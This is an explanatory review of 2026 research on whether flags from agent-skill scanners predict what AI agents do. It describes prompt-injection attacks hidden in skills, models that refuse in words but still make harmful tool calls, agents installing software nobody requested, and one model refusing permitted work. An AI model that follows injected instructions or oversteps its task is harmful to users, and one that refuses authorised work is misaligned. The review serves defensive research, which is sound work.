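*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports even higher rates by a broader standard. On system tasks, agents created unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs and altered the working environment, for example by installing extra software, in up to 53%. Both figures are maximums, not averages, and an unwanted test file is usually no more than a nuisance. But many scanners would flag a skill containing instructions to install software, and here agents installed it without being told to.

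### Instructions that agents never carry out

The opposite error can arise when agents don't read an installed skill. *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) made popular skills available to agents and assigned matching tasks, such as making a presentation or a chart. In samples of 100 tasks per agent, the agents opened the relevant SKILL.md about 48% of the time on average. An explicit instruction to use the skill raised this to 94%.

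Even after reading a skill, agents skipped some of its steps and contradicted others. These were ordinary skills meant to improve the agents' work, so safety training is unlikely to explain the omissions. Ying and colleagues suggest that some agents consult a skill only when they judge it especially helpful. One strong model opened the skill file for more than 95% of presentations but fewer than half of the charts and reports, even when told to use it.

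In their second measurement, Taneja and Weber made sure that the host model received the text by putting the whole of SKILL.md in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. They then told the agent to install the skill and confirm that it worked. They used 54 skills that had clean ratings and documented a high-consequence action, which they define as a type of action that the gate never allows without human approval, however good the agent's record. Examples include running remote code and reading credentials.

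The agent issued commands for 53 of the skills and attempted a high-consequence action in 23 of them, or 43.4% (95% confidence interval 30% to 58%). The gate stopped the attempt in all 23. If a scanner had flagged all 53 documents, a user who took each flag to mean that the agent would attempt such an action would have been wrong about 30 of them.

This rate applies to a task that pushed the agent towards the installation steps, where most of the high-consequence actions were. A flagged instruction about a later stage of the work might have had less effect. Every document contained a high-consequence instruction, so the experiment also can't show how often the agent would have attempted such an action without one. That baseline is necessary to tell how much a flag raises the probability of an attempt.

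The same documented step can also lead to different types of action. For one drawing skill, the gate classified the agent's first installation attempt as ordinary and held it for routine review. The agent then tried the same installation through a third-party mirror, and the gate classified this attempt as running remote code and blocked it. The gate's first response may have contributed to the second attempt. If so, the measured rate partly reflects the gate's own effect on the agent.

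### Why did an earlier run find only 4 of 54?

An earlier version of the paper reported that the agent attempted a high-consequence action in only 4 of 54 skills, or 7.4%. Taneja and Weber had warned that this could be too low. An agent that ran out of turns before reaching the installation step would count as never having attempted it. (A turn is one round in which the model responds and receives any results.)

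Both runs allowed four turns. The researchers think the main difference was that the later run executed the commands the gate permitted and returned their real output. When they switched execution off in a pilot, the agent spent its turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached an installation, just as in the earlier run. Four turns may be enough only when the agent's commands work, because otherwise it first has to find out why nothing is happening.

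The two runs aren't a controlled comparison, because the researchers also changed how they selected the skills. The later run took one skill per publisher and required each to document a high-consequence action. The researchers also didn't test different turn limits, so an agent with ten turns might attempt such actions in more than 43% of skills.

Someone validating a scanner with these runs could have concluded that agents attempt a documented high-consequence action either 7% or 43% of the time. Much of that difference apparently came from the test environment. A low rate is weak evidence that an agent ignores an instruction unless the agent had a realistic chance to carry it out.

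Real execution can also distort the rate. The container held a fresh Linux system, and seven skills tried to use Homebrew, a software installer popular on Macs. In one case the installation failed and the agent responded by fetching and running code from the internet, which it might not have done on a Mac with Homebrew. In other cases, missing software may have prevented an attempt that would have happened on a developer's laptop.

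### Malicious, or not permitted here?

Taneja and Weber also applied the gate's rules to the documents of 66,192 ClawHub skills, without running an agent. All three scanners and the registry's final review had rated 29,257 of these skills clean. Of those, 705 contained instructions for an action that, according to the researchers, many operators forbid agents to take unattended. In 658 of the 705, a code block instructed the agent to fetch and run remote code.

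One publisher, oomol, accounts for 506 of the 705 skills because it repeats the same installer line across its catalogue. The other 199 come from 134 publishers, most of whom contributed only one. Because the total counts documents, it is a poor measure of how common the practice is among publishers.

The oomol line downloads the company's own installer and runs it immediately, as the documentation says. Nothing about it suggests bad intent, and Taneja and Weber agree with the clean rating. A two-person startup might let an agent run it, while a bank might forbid agents to run unreviewed downloaded scripts. The text, its author's intentions and the agent's action would be the same in both cases. Even a scanner that judged malice perfectly couldn't determine whether the action was allowed, because the operator's rules aren't in the skill folder.

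To check whether the 705 were missed attacks, the researchers read a random sample of 100. In 92, the document told the agent to take the type of action that the gate had reported, and none of those 92 showed signs of malicious intent. Only one person judged the sample, and reading documented code is a poor way to find a well-hidden attack. Still, the gate's rule for remote code matched 2.25% of the skills that the registry had cleared and 1.73% of all skills, so remote code was no rarer among the cleared skills.

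The researchers did not survey operators, so the claim that many operators forbid these actions rests on two security standards. One standard, from the Center for Internet Security, requires organisations to block unauthorised scripts. The other, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires them to set and enforce policies on the software that users install. An operator could probably satisfy both by authorising oomol's installer, so the 705 skills don't necessarily break a rule under either standard.

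Taneja and Weber estimate that about 281 of the 705 flagged skills would lead an agent to attempt a forbidden action. They multiply 705 by the share of detections that were correct (92%) and the share of skills in which the agent made an attempt (43.4%). But they measured the 43.4% on skills from different publishers. Also, 506 of the 705 share one installer line, so the total would be closer to 600 if an agent reliably ran that line and about 80 if it reliably declined.

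Registries don't entirely separate malice from permission either. Koc and colleagues report that ClawHub classified pkiv/browse, a browser automation skill that openly promotes bypassing websites' bot detection, as malicious, even though it may not harm the person who installs it. They compare this to security companies' policies on potentially unwanted software. The verdict partly reflects what ClawHub is willing to distribute, and another registry could reasonably decide differently.

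A gate that enforces an operator's rules can miss malicious skills too. Taneja and Weber describe a skill that sends messages to an address written into its text, with no confirmation step. The skill contains no code for a command-level gate to check, so a scanner that examines the instructions is more likely to catch it.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Two studies from 2026 suggest that checking whether a host model refuses a flagged instruction in a chat would often wrongly predict whether it follows that instruction when it has tools. A model with tools acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that the harness carries out, and it can refuse in writing and still make a harmful call.

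In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. For each field, they wrote seven scenarios that asked for something forbidden, most using known techniques for getting round safety training. They checked every tool call against fixed rules and used text patterns to identify refusals in the model's final reply. They also varied the system prompt, which was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use.

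Even with the safety prompt, models both refused in writing and made a forbidden tool call in 219 runs, about 5% of the harmful scenarios run under that prompt. Among runs with a written refusal, the share that also contained a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% to 79.3%, depending on the model and the system prompt.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because the tool calls came before the final reply. A model might look up a patient's records and then refuse to share them. Cartagena and Teixeira count the lookup itself as the violation. That is reasonable if the model wasn't allowed to see the records, but disclosing them would be more serious. If the forbidden action is sending a file or making a payment, however, the model has already done it by the time it refuses.

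In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested chat and tool use in separate runs, which is closer to the prediction problem. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three. One version of each request was for ordinary chat, the second was for a model with tools, and the third added pressure or jailbreak-style wording to the second. Half the sets were harmful and half harmless. Twenty fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe.

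| | Cartagena and Teixeira | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Five downloadable models |
| Where the model refused | Final reply of the same run | Separate chat without tools |
| Refusals paired with a forbidden or unsafe call | 1.0% to 79.3% | 10% to 52% |
| What produces the range | Model and system prompt | Model, with ordinary tool prompts |

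The five models in Gupta's study refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When given tools, the models made unsafe calls for 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused. A system prompt with safety reminders lowered this rate in every model, but it still ranged from 3% to 39%. The rates also reflect how readily a model uses tools. Of the calls the models made in response to harmful requests, 73% to 100% were unsafe.

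The prompts for models with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole gap to the tools. In both studies, the harmful request came from the user, whereas a malicious skill typically hides its instruction in a task the user requested in good faith. The studies are good evidence that a chat refusal is an unreliable predictor, but their percentages may not apply to skills.

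Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless chat requests to find a pattern associated with refusal, then measured the pattern's strength when the model had tools. It was weaker than in chat in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe call fairly well. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in the fifth, mostly because the model made no call. A weakened tendency to refuse therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

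Training a model to refuse in text doesn't reliably make its tool use match what it writes. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that declined a request in words after they had already called a search tool. In a small pilot, the researchers trained several models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. Three of the models then made fewer harmful tool calls and still handled harmless requests properly, but two others stopped using the tool even for harmless requests.

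## How much does the outcome depend on the host model?

The outcome depends heavily on the host model. In one benchmark, one host model carried out 68% of the plainly harmful instructions that researchers had put into skills, while another carried out 8.5%. The harness also matters because it affects what the model reads and which of its actions go ahead. A scanner's finding is the same whichever host model and harness are used.

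### Three steps from text to effect

A flagged line takes effect only if it gets into the host model's context, the model attempts the action, and the harness lets the action run. The probability of the effect is therefore a product:

P(effect) = P(loaded) × P(attempted, given loaded) × P(allowed, given attempted)

Each probability in the formula is conditional on the step before it, so the steps don't have to be independent. But all three probabilities must describe the same skill, task and set-up. Multiplying a loading rate from one study by an attempt rate from another gives only a rough guess.

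As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a skill tells the agent to upload a log file to an outside address.

| Host | Loaded | Attempted | Allowed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host A, no approval step | 90% | 60% | 100% | 54% |
| Host B, no approval step | 90% | 5% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Host B, user must approve uploads | 90% | 5% | 20% | 0.9% |

If a user took the flag to mean that the upload would happen, they would be right about half the time with Host A and less than 1% of the time with Host B with approvals. But these rates are per session, and at 0.9% per session, the chance of at least one upload in 100 independent sessions is about 60%.

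The product covers only effects caused by the flagged line. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillSentry* that an agent may do the same thing without the skill, in which case the skill isn't the cause.

### How often the text reaches the model

Ying and colleagues found that agents often leave a relevant skill unopened. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which the descriptions of 64 out of 600 skills did not get the agent to load them. They have designed a 20,400-trial study to measure how loading depends on the description, the competing skills and the wording of the task.

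A host model can look safer than it is if the agent never reads the harmful instruction. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recorded whether the agent opened or ran the file containing the harmful content. It tested eight combinations of model and harness on 879 attacks, then ran two of the models in a second harness. The table covers the 687 attacks meant to do harm within a single session. The "reached" column is calculated from the other two.

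| Model | Harness | Reached the file | Effect once reached | Effect overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 66% | 41.3% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenCode | 87% | 40.5% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 95% | 90.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenCode | 89% | 85.6% | 76.1% |

"Effect once reached" combines the formula's second and third factors because the researchers checked whether the harm occurred, not whether the model attempted it.

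Attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded less often in Claude Code than in OpenCode because the model reached the file less often. Once it had reached the file, the attacks succeeded almost equally often in both. The gap was wider for the 192 attacks whose harm appears only in a later session, which succeeded 9.4% of the time in Claude Code and 39.5% in OpenCode. For these attacks, the implied share of runs that reached the file was 23% in Claude Code and 74% in OpenCode. The 192 attacks use only six skills, so one or two unusual skills could account for much of the gap.

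The share of runs that reached the file is probably higher here than in ordinary use, because for the single-session attacks the researchers used only files that agents had opened in at least 30% of normal runs of the task.

### Identical instructions, different models

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of host models. The researchers inserted instructions into 23 skills, gave agents ordinary tasks that used those skills, and had a language model check the logs to see whether the agent had carried out the inserted instruction. Some instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files. Others were harmful only in some contexts, such as backing up documents to an outside server, which an employer might or might not allow.

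For the second kind, the researchers also added a policy to the agent's standing instructions. This policy either warned against the action or permitted it. The table gives the share of instructions each model carried out.

| Host model | Plainly harmful | Context-dependent, no policy | With a warning | With permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
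| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |

(The paper's main text gives a higher range for context-dependent instructions without a policy, 41% to 79%. The figures here come from its full table of results.)

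The rates for plainly harmful instructions rest on 82 cases per model, so the gap between Haiku and Opus could be chance, but the gap between Haiku and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini is too large for that. Haiku also completed only 65% of the users' own tasks when there was no policy, compared with 96% for Opus, so its low rates may partly reflect that it completes fewer tasks in general. Each model ran in its own developer's harness, so the table compares combinations of model and harness, not models alone.

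The same change in context can have opposite effects on two models. Permission to carry out an instruction raised the rate at which Gemini 3 Flash did so from 67.6% to 85.6%, but lowered Opus 4.5's rate from 26.6% to 1.4%. Carrying out a permitted instruction is correct, so Opus was refusing authorised work. In some runs it described the permission as part of an attack. A scanner with access to the policy but no information about the model would still have trouble predicting the model's behaviour.

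Schmotz and colleagues also had the models review skills before use, much as a scanner's model review does. GPT-5.2-Codex advised against using 93% of the skills that contained an inserted instruction. As a host model, it carried out 43% of the plainly harmful instructions and 60% of the context-dependent ones. The two tests didn't necessarily cover the same items, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model's review of a text is a poor predictor of how that same model will act on it.

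Ning and colleagues ran scanners on the same attacks they gave to agents. Cisco's skill-scanner detected 21.5% of the single-session attacks when it used GPT-5.5 for its model review and 55.6% when it used Opus 4.7. Detection was low partly because the tool that built the attacks had revised them in response to a detector. The attacks' success rate ranged from 27.4% to 86.3% across the eight main combinations of model and harness. The researchers report detection and success rates separately, so it is unclear whether scanners tended to catch the attacks that worked.

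Host models differ much less when the harmful content is in a script than when it is in plain text. In a breakdown covering six of the combinations, plain-text instructions took effect in 19.2% of cases with Opus 4.7 and 89.4% with GPT-5.4, while the range for harmful code in scripts was 66.3% to 88.0%. Agents often ran a skill's scripts without reading them. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of OpenClaw, similarly reports that executable content led to the harmful action at least 77% of the time with each of four models. A correct finding about a script is therefore more likely to hold across hosts than one about a plain-text instruction.

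### What the harness adds

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, changed the harness while keeping the model and files the same. Their agents set up software projects whose documentation pointed to an unsafe source, and the researchers counted how often the agent noticed before installing anything. In one case, the agent caught the problem in all 10 runs with one harness but in only 9 of 30 runs with the other. In a closely related case, the same switch had the opposite effect, raising the count from 0 of 10 to 10 of 10. Neither harness was safer in general, so a fixed correction for each harness wouldn't work.

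Some apparent harness effects may be noise. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on ordinary coding tasks, then repeated the runs unchanged. Switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode's success rate trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. These results measure success on harmless tasks rather than compliance with harmful text, but any study that reports a harness effect should also report how much results change on a rerun.

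The harness also controls the third factor, whether an attempted action goes ahead. Claude Code normally shows the user a command and waits for approval. The other three harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested run commands immediately when the user starts them with certain settings. If a user approves everything out of habit, nearly every attempted action goes ahead, but a gate like the one Taneja and Weber tested can block some actions entirely.

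None of these studies measured how often people approve a harmful action, so the 20% in the invented example is not based on data. *HarnessSafe* (2026), which evaluates the harness and model together, ran all 328 of its cases under the most permissive settings that work without a user. Results from such tests are closer to the first two rows of the example than to the third.

### New versions of the same model

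A model update can raise the attempt rate as well as lower it. When Schmotz and colleagues tested context-dependent instructions without a policy, Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out 37.4% of them and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, carried out 67.6%. The newer model also completed more of the users' own tasks (93.5% versus 70.7%), so it may simply have been better at following any instructions in the skill.

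Later Claude models, by contrast, became more resistant to attack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a benchmark of harmful instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, but barely changed for OpenAI's models, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5's rate on a single attempt was 0.2%, so whether it counts as safe depends on how many attempts an attacker gets.

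These rates are much lower than those in *Skill-Inject*, but they don't show that the problem has mostly gone away, because the benchmarks differ. Agents also have more reason to trust a skill than a web page, since the user installed the skill for the agent to follow.

### Why host models respond differently

Developers train some models to refuse harmful requests much more readily than others. On the single-session attacks in *SkillHarm*, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code explicitly refused in 37.8% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.4 in Codex and 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI.

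Recognising harm and refusing are also partly separate inside a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examined small downloadable models and found that internal activity at one position in the prompt reflected the instruction's harmfulness, while activity at another reflected the decision to refuse. Changing the formatting around the instruction reduced one model's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59%. This separation may help explain how GPT-5.2-Codex could reject a skill as a reviewer and follow it as a host, although nobody has tested that model in this way.

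A second cause is the priority a model gives to different sources of text. Developers try to train models to put system instructions above the user's, and both above text from third parties. A common defence is to ignore any instruction found in data, such as a web page. That doesn't work for skills, which consist of third-party instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. The model has to decide which of those instructions are acceptable, and models evidently differ in which ones they accept.

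Warnings from the developer or employer help some models more than others. In *Skill-Inject*, a specific warning cut GPT-5.2's attack success rate from 30.2% to 6.5%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 46.0% to 42.4%. When Ning and colleagues gave a general warning about malicious skills, nearly all of their agents still carried out more than 70% of the attacks. They had selected those attacks because they worked well without a warning, so the 70% overstates how often such a warning would fail across all attacks. For Codex, both teams had to put the warning in a project file, where the model may give it less priority than a true system instruction.

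The user's task affects the outcome mainly by determining which skills the agent loads. Schmotz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between four versions of the user's request once a skill was in use. The position of the harmful line within the file mattered more. A scanner that matches a phrase reports the same finding wherever the phrase appears.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so identical runs can end differently. Bagmar and Saraf ran 72 pairings of a scenario with a model and harness ten times each. All ten runs had the same outcome in 56 pairings, and the outcomes differed in the other 16. Even when all ten runs match, the true rate of that outcome could still be about 74%. *SkillHarm* has one run per attack for each combination, which is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of attacks but gives little information about any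 particular one.

### Harmful prompts and harmful responses in chat

Chat safety research has a simpler version of the same problem, without files or tools. Datasets can label whether a prompt asks for something harmful and whether the model's response was harmful, but many have only one of these labels. *WildGuard* (2024) describes HarmBench as having 239 prompts labelled for prompt harm and a separate set of 602 prompts with responses labelled for response harm. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes XSTest-RESP, which labels harmful responses and refusals separately and builds on XSTest, a collection that includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

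In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) labeled both prompts and the responses to them. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven downloadable models and had another model judge the 41,944 usable responses. The prompt and response labels agreed for only 50.46% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.06. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were judged harmful.

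When the prompt label and the response disagree, the prompt is almost always labelled malicious and the response is harmless. The published totals imply that about 97% of harmful responses came from prompts labelled malicious (recall), but only about 7% of prompts with that label led to a harmful response (precision). The label is still somewhat useful, since the chance of a harmful response falls to around 0.25% when the prompt is labelled harmless. But if someone blocked every prompt labelled malicious, about 93% of the blocked exchanges would have been safe.

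Part of the gap comes from the labels. In two of the four prompt sources, "malicious" means an attempt to override the model's instructions, whether or not the requested output is harmful. The judging model is probably a smaller problem. On a sample of 1,050 responses, two human annotators agreed with the prompt labels 57% and 61% of the time, close to the judge's 63%.

Whether a prompt drew a harmful response also depended on which model answered it. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 did so from exactly one and only 18 from all seven. This variation between models is a more useful result than the rates of harmful responses. The models had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the rates may not apply to leading models.

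Mishra and colleagues then tested how well five safety classifiers predicted harmful responses. Without retraining, the classifiers' precision ranged from 5% to 38% when they were given only the prompt. After retraining on examples with response labels, four of the five reached 46% to 49% with the prompt alone and 58% to 64% with the response as well. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, rose from 7% with the prompt alone to 75% with the response as well. Given only the prompt, even the retrained classifiers were therefore wrong about more than half of the prompts they flagged.

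Shire and Kim found that detectors also flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. These flags are wrong about both the prompt's intent and the host model's response.

### Warning about hosts that aren't installed yet

The best defence of scanners is that a warning can be useful even if the current host model would refuse. Users switch models, developers release new versions, and a registry serves people with many different hosts. If someone installs a skill because their current model ignores a harmful line in it, that line will still be there when they move to a more compliant model. A user who switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash would have moved to a more compliant model without changing any of their skills.

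A registry should therefore consider the whole range of hosts. The eight models in the *Skill-Inject* table carried out an average of 38% of the plainly harmful instructions. If users were spread evenly across them, a warning that the agent will carry out such an instruction would be right in more than a third of the sessions in which the agent used the skill, even though it would usually be wrong for Haiku. Harmful skills rarely offer anything that a harmless alternative doesn't, so users lose little when a registry blocks them.

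This argument is weaker for text that merely looks suspicious. In the chat data, at most 509 of the roughly 3,180 prompts labelled malicious, or 16%, drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. Even if a flag means only that some host might respond harmfully, at least 84% of those flags were wrong for the models tested. Testing more models or repeating attempts would raise the share that proved correct, but no test could refute a claim about every possible future host. A company that uses one model in one harness can test that combination directly, as long as it repeats the test when either changes.

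## How can a flagged behaviour be tested by running the model?

An investigator can test a flagged behaviour by giving the skill to an agent in a sealed environment, asking it to do an ordinary task, and checking whether the predicted event happens. Repeating the runs without the flagged passage shows how much the passage contributed.

The practice of running suspicious software to see what it does predates AI agents. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a 2014 study that ran 48,332 browser extensions and a 2020 study that ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills. Agent skills add a source of uncertainty, because their effect depends on how a host model responds to the text, and that response may change from one run to the next.

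### From a finding to a recorded event

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that starts from a scanner's finding. One of its examples is pptx_skill, which edits PowerPoint presentations. Step 6 of the skill's editing instructions tells the agent to always run a backup script on the finished file, and the script uploads the file to an outside server. Suppose a scanner has flagged this step.

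The investigator first needs to define an event that can be checked in a log. "Data theft" is too vague, but "text from the user's presentation appears in a request to an outside server" would do. The event should also match the claim. If the claim is about the host model's conduct, an attempted upload counts even if the sandbox blocks it, but if the claim is about harm, the upload has to succeed. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) uses the second standard and counts an attack only when evidence confirms its effect.

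Zhao and colleagues run their tests in a disposable sandbox with made-up files and canaries, which are decoy credentials that don't work anywhere. Each canary contains a value unique to one run, so an investigator who finds that value in outgoing traffic knows which run it came from. For pptx_skill, a random string on one of the slides would serve the same purpose. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) left the agent framework and model unmodified but sent every outgoing connection to receivers the researchers owned. An upload can then go through without any data reaching an attacker.

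The task should be an ordinary request, such as changing the title on slide 2, because asking the agent to run the backup script would only test whether it obeys the user. The task also has to lead the agent to the flagged step. The backup instruction is in the section on editing existing presentations, so asking for a new presentation might never trigger it.

During the run, the sandbox records tool calls, processes, file access and network traffic. *MalSkillBench* monitors every process that the agent starts, directly or indirectly, and ignores traffic to the model's own provider. The agent's account of what it did is not enough. Truong-Le and colleagues point out that a reported refusal doesn't prove that the action never happened.

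The last step is to interpret the record by a rule written in advance. Zhao and colleagues use such rules, rather than the judgement of the agent or the model that wrote the task, to classify a finding as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. A finding counts as refuted only if the flagged operation ran under full monitoring without the predicted consequence. They designed these categories to help decide whether a skill is malicious, so a study of the host model's conduct has to count some of the same records differently.

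| What the record shows | Is the skill malicious? | Does this host do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The marked text reaches the outside server | Confirmed | Event |
| The script runs under full monitoring and sends nothing | Refuted | No event |
| The agent reads step 6 and declines | Inconclusive | No event |
| The agent never opens the skill | Inconclusive | No event, but left out of the rate for runs that loaded the skill |
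| Monitoring fails | Inconclusive | Left out |

A study of conduct needs to record refusals, even though a refusal reveals little about the skill's author. When *MalSkillBench* verifies skills with injected instructions, it counts a run as positive if the agent recognises the injection and refuses it. This helps to confirm that a skill contains an attack, but anyone who used those labels as a record of conduct would be counting refusals as compliance.

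Zhao and colleagues applied their method to 66,157 ClawHub skills. Static analysis picked out 2,473 candidates. After test runs to gather evidence, human reviewers made the final decisions and confirmed 627 as malicious.

### With and without the passage

An agent editing slides would hardly send them to a stranger's server unprompted, so an upload by pptx_skill is easy to attribute. Other events are common even without the flagged text. The line "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3" suggests that the agent will start phase 3 without asking, but many agents would do that anyway. The investigator therefore runs two versions of the skill that differ only in that line, and subtracts one event rate from the other:

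effect of the passage = P(event | passage present) − P(event | passage removed)

In this invented example, an agent runs each version 100 times, and a scripted user answers "yes" to any question.

| Version | Started phase 3 without asking | Asked first | Never reached phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the line | 66 | 24 | 10 |
| Without the line | 39 | 51 | 10 |

The agent goes ahead without asking 66% of the time with the line and 39% of the time without it, so the line's effect is 27 percentage points. Someone who predicted this behaviour from the flag would be right 66% of the time, but more than half of those events would probably have happened without the line.

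The 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 14 to 40 points. With only 20 runs of each version, and events in 13 and 8 of them, the estimate would be 25 points with an interval of −5 to 55, so the investigator couldn't rule out that the line has no effect. An effect can also be negative, for example if a host model treats the line as suspicious and so asks more often.

The 20 runs that never reached phase 3 stay in the totals. Dropping them could distort the comparison, since the line might change how often the agent reaches phase 3. Deleting a line can also disturb the text around it, so a careful investigator might add a third version that replaces the line with a neutral sentence.

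Researchers have used the same design for other parts of an agent's input. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) asked a model the same question with and without an irrelevant cue, such as the opening line of a Python script, and compared how often it called a tool. *PRISM* (2026) removed tools instead of text and reset the environment before each run. Because the experimenters decide which version runs, they can estimate both rates directly, without correcting for other differences between the runs.

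*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted one document from a search agent's results and replayed the session from that step, reusing the log of everything before it. An investigator could reduce the noise in the same way, by recording a session up to the moment when SKILL.md loads and then continuing from there with each version.

Some tests withhold the whole skill. Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) did this at NVIDIA in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* to measure how useful skills are. Across 947 paired cases, having the skill raised a composite performance score by an average of 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.23), and it helped in 72.8% of cases. They also found that as the underlying model improved, scores could rise while the skill's contribution shrank. Similarly, a newer model that rarely asks permission might have a high event rate even though the flagged line adds little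 to that rate.

Running the model without the skill can show whether the skill as a whole caused an event. If the scanner flagged one passage, the investigator also has to run the model with only that passage removed to find out whether it was responsible.

### How many runs are enough?

One run in which the event occurs proves that it can occur, but one run without it proves very little. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no event in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

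upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without an event | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Taneja and Weber use the ten-run figure to argue against letting an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals. For larger numbers of runs, 3/n is a good approximation.

Even at a rate of 1%, a skill used in 10,000 sessions would cause about 100 events. Bringing the bound down to 1% takes 300 runs. If each run takes a minute, that is five hours, and a paired test takes twice as long.

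The bound also depends on what the runs covered. If the agent reached the flagged step in only 12 of 20 clean runs, the rate of the flagged behaviour at that step could still be 22%. Running one task 300 times gives little evidence of how the agent would handle a different one.

Scripts are deterministic, so one fully monitored run can justify rejecting a finding about a script. But one clean run is very little evidence against a finding about an instruction written in prose.

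### SkillSentry's four runs

SkillSentry, which Li and colleagues published in August 2026, automates much of this procedure. It first uses a language model to work out which files, operations and destinations the skill's advertised task requires. Li and colleagues call this list the capability contract, and a skill can't add to it by requesting more permissions.

The tool then looks through the instructions and scripts for anything that might exceed the contract. It turns each finding into a test plan that specifies a possible trigger, the expected action, why the action would be excessive, and what evidence would show that it happened. A model then reviews the plans and discards any that the skill's text doesn't support.

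For each plan, SkillSentry runs the same task four times from matching starting states. Two runs use an ordinary environment that contains only what the task needs, and two add a decoy chosen to trigger the suspected behaviour. Suppose the tool suspects that a document formatter steals passwords. A positive result might look like this:

| Environment | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
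| Ordinary | Formats the document | Formats the document |
| With a decoy password file | Formats the document | Formats the document and uploads the passwords |

SkillSentry discards any effect that also occurs without the skill. It reports a violation only if a remaining effect was completed, has a basis in the skill's text, and isn't necessary for the advertised task. Touching the decoy isn't enough. If the runs never reach the suspected behaviour, SkillSentry reports the result as "unresolved".

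One published case is oura-briefing, a skill that, according to its documentation, deletes temporary files only after the user confirms. SkillSentry put decoy files in the relevant folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The files disappeared when the skill was on but not when it was off, and a repeat gave the same result. The scanner skill-vetter had relied on the documentation and rated the skill normal.

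A single control run is weak evidence that the agent never does the same thing on its own. The evidence is somewhat stronger when the skill's text must also explain the effect and when the suspicious operation is repeated, as Li and colleagues report for two of their three cases. In another case, Mission Control, a supposedly read-only dashboard, includes an optional setup script that makes a shared folder writable by every user of the computer. SkillSentry ran the script and observed the change, but this reveals less about how an agent would behave, because an agent asked to show the dashboard might never run the script.

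Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with existing scanners on three benchmarks. HarmfulSkillBench contains only harmful skills, so it has no false positive rate.

| Scanner | HarmfulSkillBench recall | SkillTrustBench recall | SkillTrustBench false positives | MalSkillBench recall | MalSkillBench false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 99.5% | 96.1% | 4.2% | 94.7% | 2.3% |
| skill-vetter in OpenClaw | 89.0% | 97.5% | 49.5% | 98.7% | 3.9% |
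| skill-scanner with model review | 5.0% | 97.0% | 53.7% | 96.2% | 38.8% |
| SkillSpector with model review | 10.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 20.9% |

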